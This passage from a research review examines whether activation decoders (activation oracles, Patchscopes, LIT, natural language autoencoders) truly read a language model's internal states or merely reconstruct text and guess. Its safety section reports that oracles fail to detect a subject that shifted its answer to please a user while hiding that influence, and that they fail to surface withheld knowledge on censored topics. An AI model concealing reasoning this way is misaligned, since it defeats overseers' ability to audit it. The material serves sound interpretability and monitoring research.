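The next experiment removed the vocabulary problem. The researchers invented 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and taught the subject these people's attributes. They also fine-tuned the decoder on 160 of the people before training it to decode, then tested it on the other 40. In another experiment, they used the decoder that had learnt the invented facts on a subject that had not learnt them.

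| Who had learnt the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only (original 72 people) | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Decoder only | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |

Accuracy was slightly higher when the subject had none of the knowledge, but it should have fallen to chance if the decoder had been using the subject's knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues conclude that the decoder's own knowledge matters more than what is in the activation.

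The last two rows are not quite comparable. The decoder-only test seems to have included people the decoder had learnt about, so it could recover a name and then recall the answer. In the other test, the decoder had never encountered the people, but it could have scored above zero by guessing from the short list of answers. With ten equally common answers, guessing would score 10% on average, and it could score higher if some answers were more common than others.

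The same doubt applies to the probe, which the researchers trained on the subject's activations for the 160 people. The probe scored 25%, and they think this probably reflects knowledge in the activations. But a probe that always chose the most common answer might have scored as well, and the study doesn't report that baseline. We therefore don't know how much a perfect decoder could have extracted, so the failure of LIT and Patchscopes is less conclusive than the shuffled-label result.

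### Small sets of possible answers

Guessing could explain Patchscopes' apparent success on two attributes in the shuffled version of PersonaQA, where it scored 24% for sports and 27% for board games. There are only so many popular sports and board games, and Patchscopes gets 32 attempts with Llama, one per layer. To measure how often guessing would succeed, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama model the same questions 32 times without any activations and counted a success if any attempt was right.

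It scored 19% on both attributes. On favourite food and drink, which have many more possible answers, both methods scored about zero. Most of Patchscopes' apparent success therefore came from repeated guesses. The early tests that counted a correct answer at any layer as a success had no such control.

LIT has only one attempt, and it scored 8% for sports and 1% for board games. A short list of answers can still raise the score of a decoder with one attempt, but by much less.

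### Activation oracles recover some of the missing facts

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether broader training would help. The original PersonaQA was not public, so they made their own version with 100 fictional people who had ordinary names and shuffled facts. Maria Silva, for example, might like pizza and the board game mancala. As before, the subject saw only a sentence with the person's name. The oracle was built from the original model, so it had never learnt about these people.

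On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training mixture. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

Text inversion can't easily explain these results, because the text contained only a name and the shuffling had broken the link between names and facts. Guessing is also unlikely to explain them. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would usually be right 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to have extracted some of what the subject had learned from fine-tuning.

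It is unclear whether 14% is a low score for this test. The subjects answered open questions about the people correctly over 80% of the time, but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. They had too few examples of each answer to train a probe, so they mention the earlier study's 25% as a rough guide to what is achievable. That figure may itself be partly guesswork, so it is not a reliable ceiling.

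The secret words in the Taboo models are similar evidence, since they never appear in the subject's text. Autoencoders can also give different answers for different subjects when the text is identical. An oracle can therefore do more than invert text, but the PersonaQA results suggest that it does this much less reliably than its scores on ordinary questions would imply.

### Questions designed against text inversion

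Training an oracle to predict nearby tokens rewards it for reconstructing text. Bauer and colleagues tried to change that. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the subject's activations on that part. They then trained the oracle on activations from the first part only.

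They scored oracles on AObench, a new set of tests, with scores adjusted so that 0 means chance. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with the new ones raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. One test gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ, which they should if the oracle uses more than the tokens. The new oracles did considerably better on this test.

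Bauer and colleagues also asked the original oracle and a text baseline why a model was about to backtrack. The baseline was Qwen3-8B, which answered from the full text, without activations. The oracle matched the baseline when given activations from about 20 tokens, and did better with 50.

However, this Qwen model had no special training for the task. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the oracle's task with the text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They say they are too uncertain about this run to treat it as strong evidence. Even if the result held up, the oracle could still be reading the activations, because a copy of the subject could match it by recomputing them from the text, just as Qwen could when predicting its own answers. But an auditor who has the text and the subject's weights would gain little from decoding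 vectors. An oracle could still be useful for a subject fine-tuned separately, because a copy of the original model would not reproduce the changed activations.

### Tests that text inversion cannot solve

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 study, tested the public Qwen3 oracles on three tasks where the nearby text doesn't help. The oracles scored at or near chance on all three.

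In one test, the oracle had to predict the subject's answer to an arithmetic problem from activations taken just before the subject answered. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another test, the subject had changed its answer to suit a user's preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this from honest reasoning. The third test used logic puzzles with a key piece of information missing, and the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the subject.

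Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the near-chance accuracy to the Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "No". On their own sycophancy test, they found that this tendency hid an informative leaning. That is a good reason not to conclude that the oracle detected nothing, but it doesn't apply to the arithmetic task, which has no yes-or-no answer. The sycophancy result also doesn't show where the leaning came from. Sycophantic and honest reasoning may use different words, and an oracle could pick up that difference.

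The oracles did better at explaining why a subject was about to backtrack, until the researchers put a different mistake in the earlier reasoning. After that change, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations they had received, which is what text inversion would produce.

In one test, researchers steered the subject by adding a direction to its activations, and the public oracles detected this before the subject's output showed any sign of it. The oracles can therefore detect some changes that the text doesn't reveal, but noticing an added direction is probably easier than extracting an intermediate result from the subject's own computation.

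### Where descriptions beat the text

Natural language autoencoders face the same objection, because a description that quotes the input can help to rebuild the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that received activations from those 12 positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. Descriptions from the standard version, which receives one activation, quoted about three.

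The study also tested whether Qwen3-8B could estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, after the researchers had removed texts that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was in the text. Decoding therefore seems to have revealed something that Qwen's activations represent but Qwen does not report when asked. But the result might also be due to the decoder's training. Before its main training, the decoder learned from notes in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the features of a text most useful for predicting the next word. The Qwen model that answered from the text had no such training. A fairer baseline would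 train Qwen on the same notes, with the text as input.

Word arithmetic tests the decoder on vectors that have no original text to recover. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words to represent an analogy, so that "Rome" minus "Italy" plus "France", for example, should represent Paris. The descriptions named the target word 80% to 87% of the time, and 91% to 95% of the time among those that mentioned neither of the added words. In analogies where the third word ("France" in this example) never led to the target on its own, descriptions of the combined vector still named it 77% to 82% of the time. The decoder was clearly using the vector, though its own knowledge of capitals may have supplied part of the answer.

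Decoders have been less useful for predicting how a subject would behave under different conditions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three activation-based tools on predicting whether particular edits to a prompt would change the subject's behaviour, and none improved on predictions from the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Li, Guo and colleagues similarly found that the vector improved similar predictions by only about four points.

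### When the oracle already knows the secret

Censored topics show how hard it is to separate the decoder's knowledge from the subject's. Chinese models such as Qwen may refuse to discuss politically sensitive events even though they learnt about them in training. An auditor could use an oracle to look for this withheld knowledge, but an oracle built from Qwen learnt about the same events from the same data, so a correct description of a censored event doesn't show that the subject was representing the event when it refused. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers on these topics.

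The oracle's confidence doesn't show whether it read the activation either. Torrielli and colleagues asked oracles to rate their confidence as a number, but the ratings gave no useful signal. Agreement between repeated answers works better. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues found that at least eight of ten answers agreed in about a fifth of cases, and 94% of those cases were correct, compared with 47% overall. But agreement shows only that the answer is stable. A decoder that infers a person's country from their name would presumably give the same country every time.

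A more direct check is to withhold the activation or replace it with one from an unrelated text. If the oracle still gives the same answer, it did not need the subject's state to produce it. The study of safety-relevant tasks recommends withholding the activation as a standard control for oracles.

### How this affects the gap between same-model and cross-model decoding

Decoders' scores are closer together when a test includes questions that any decoder could answer without the vector. Suppose two decoders both answer half of the questions correctly from general knowledge or by guessing, and on the other half one is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their total scores are 80% and 70%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 10. Offering few answer choices or allowing repeated attempts has the same effect.

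The gap widens instead if only the subject's own decoder can answer without the vector. Hint removal is an extreme case, because the whole 25-point gap arose without any activation. Shared training data could have a similar effect on factual questions, since a decoder from the same family as the subject is more likely to know the same obscure facts and make the same mistakes.

Text inversion can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how well the outside decoder has learnt to convert the subject's vectors. Ministral could not recover the input well enough, so the gap widened. The Qwen decoders in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* recovered it well enough to nearly close the gap. A decoder can close the gap this way without learning to extract anything the subject added to its input.

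Extra knowledge can help or hurt an outside decoder, depending on what counts as a correct answer. Most tests compare the answer with the truth or with a description written by someone else. On these tests, a larger decoder can give a better answer from the same recovered name because it knows more about it, as Vicuna 13B may have done with Vicuna 7B's activations. If the correct answer is what the subject believes, that knowledge can cause errors whenever the subject is wrong or has learnt something unusual. An auditor usually wants to know what the subject believes, so the most knowledgeable decoder is not necessarily the best choice.

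The tests with invented people, secret words and censored topics all used decoders from the subject's own family. The tests of decoders from unrelated families mostly covered information that was in the text or followed from it. To separate the effect of shared coordinates from that of shared knowledge, researchers could teach a subject shuffled facts about fictional people, then train a copy of the subject from before that teaching and an unrelated model of the same size to decode its activations. Both decoders would need to know the possible answers but not the people, and researchers would need to test both with and without the activations.
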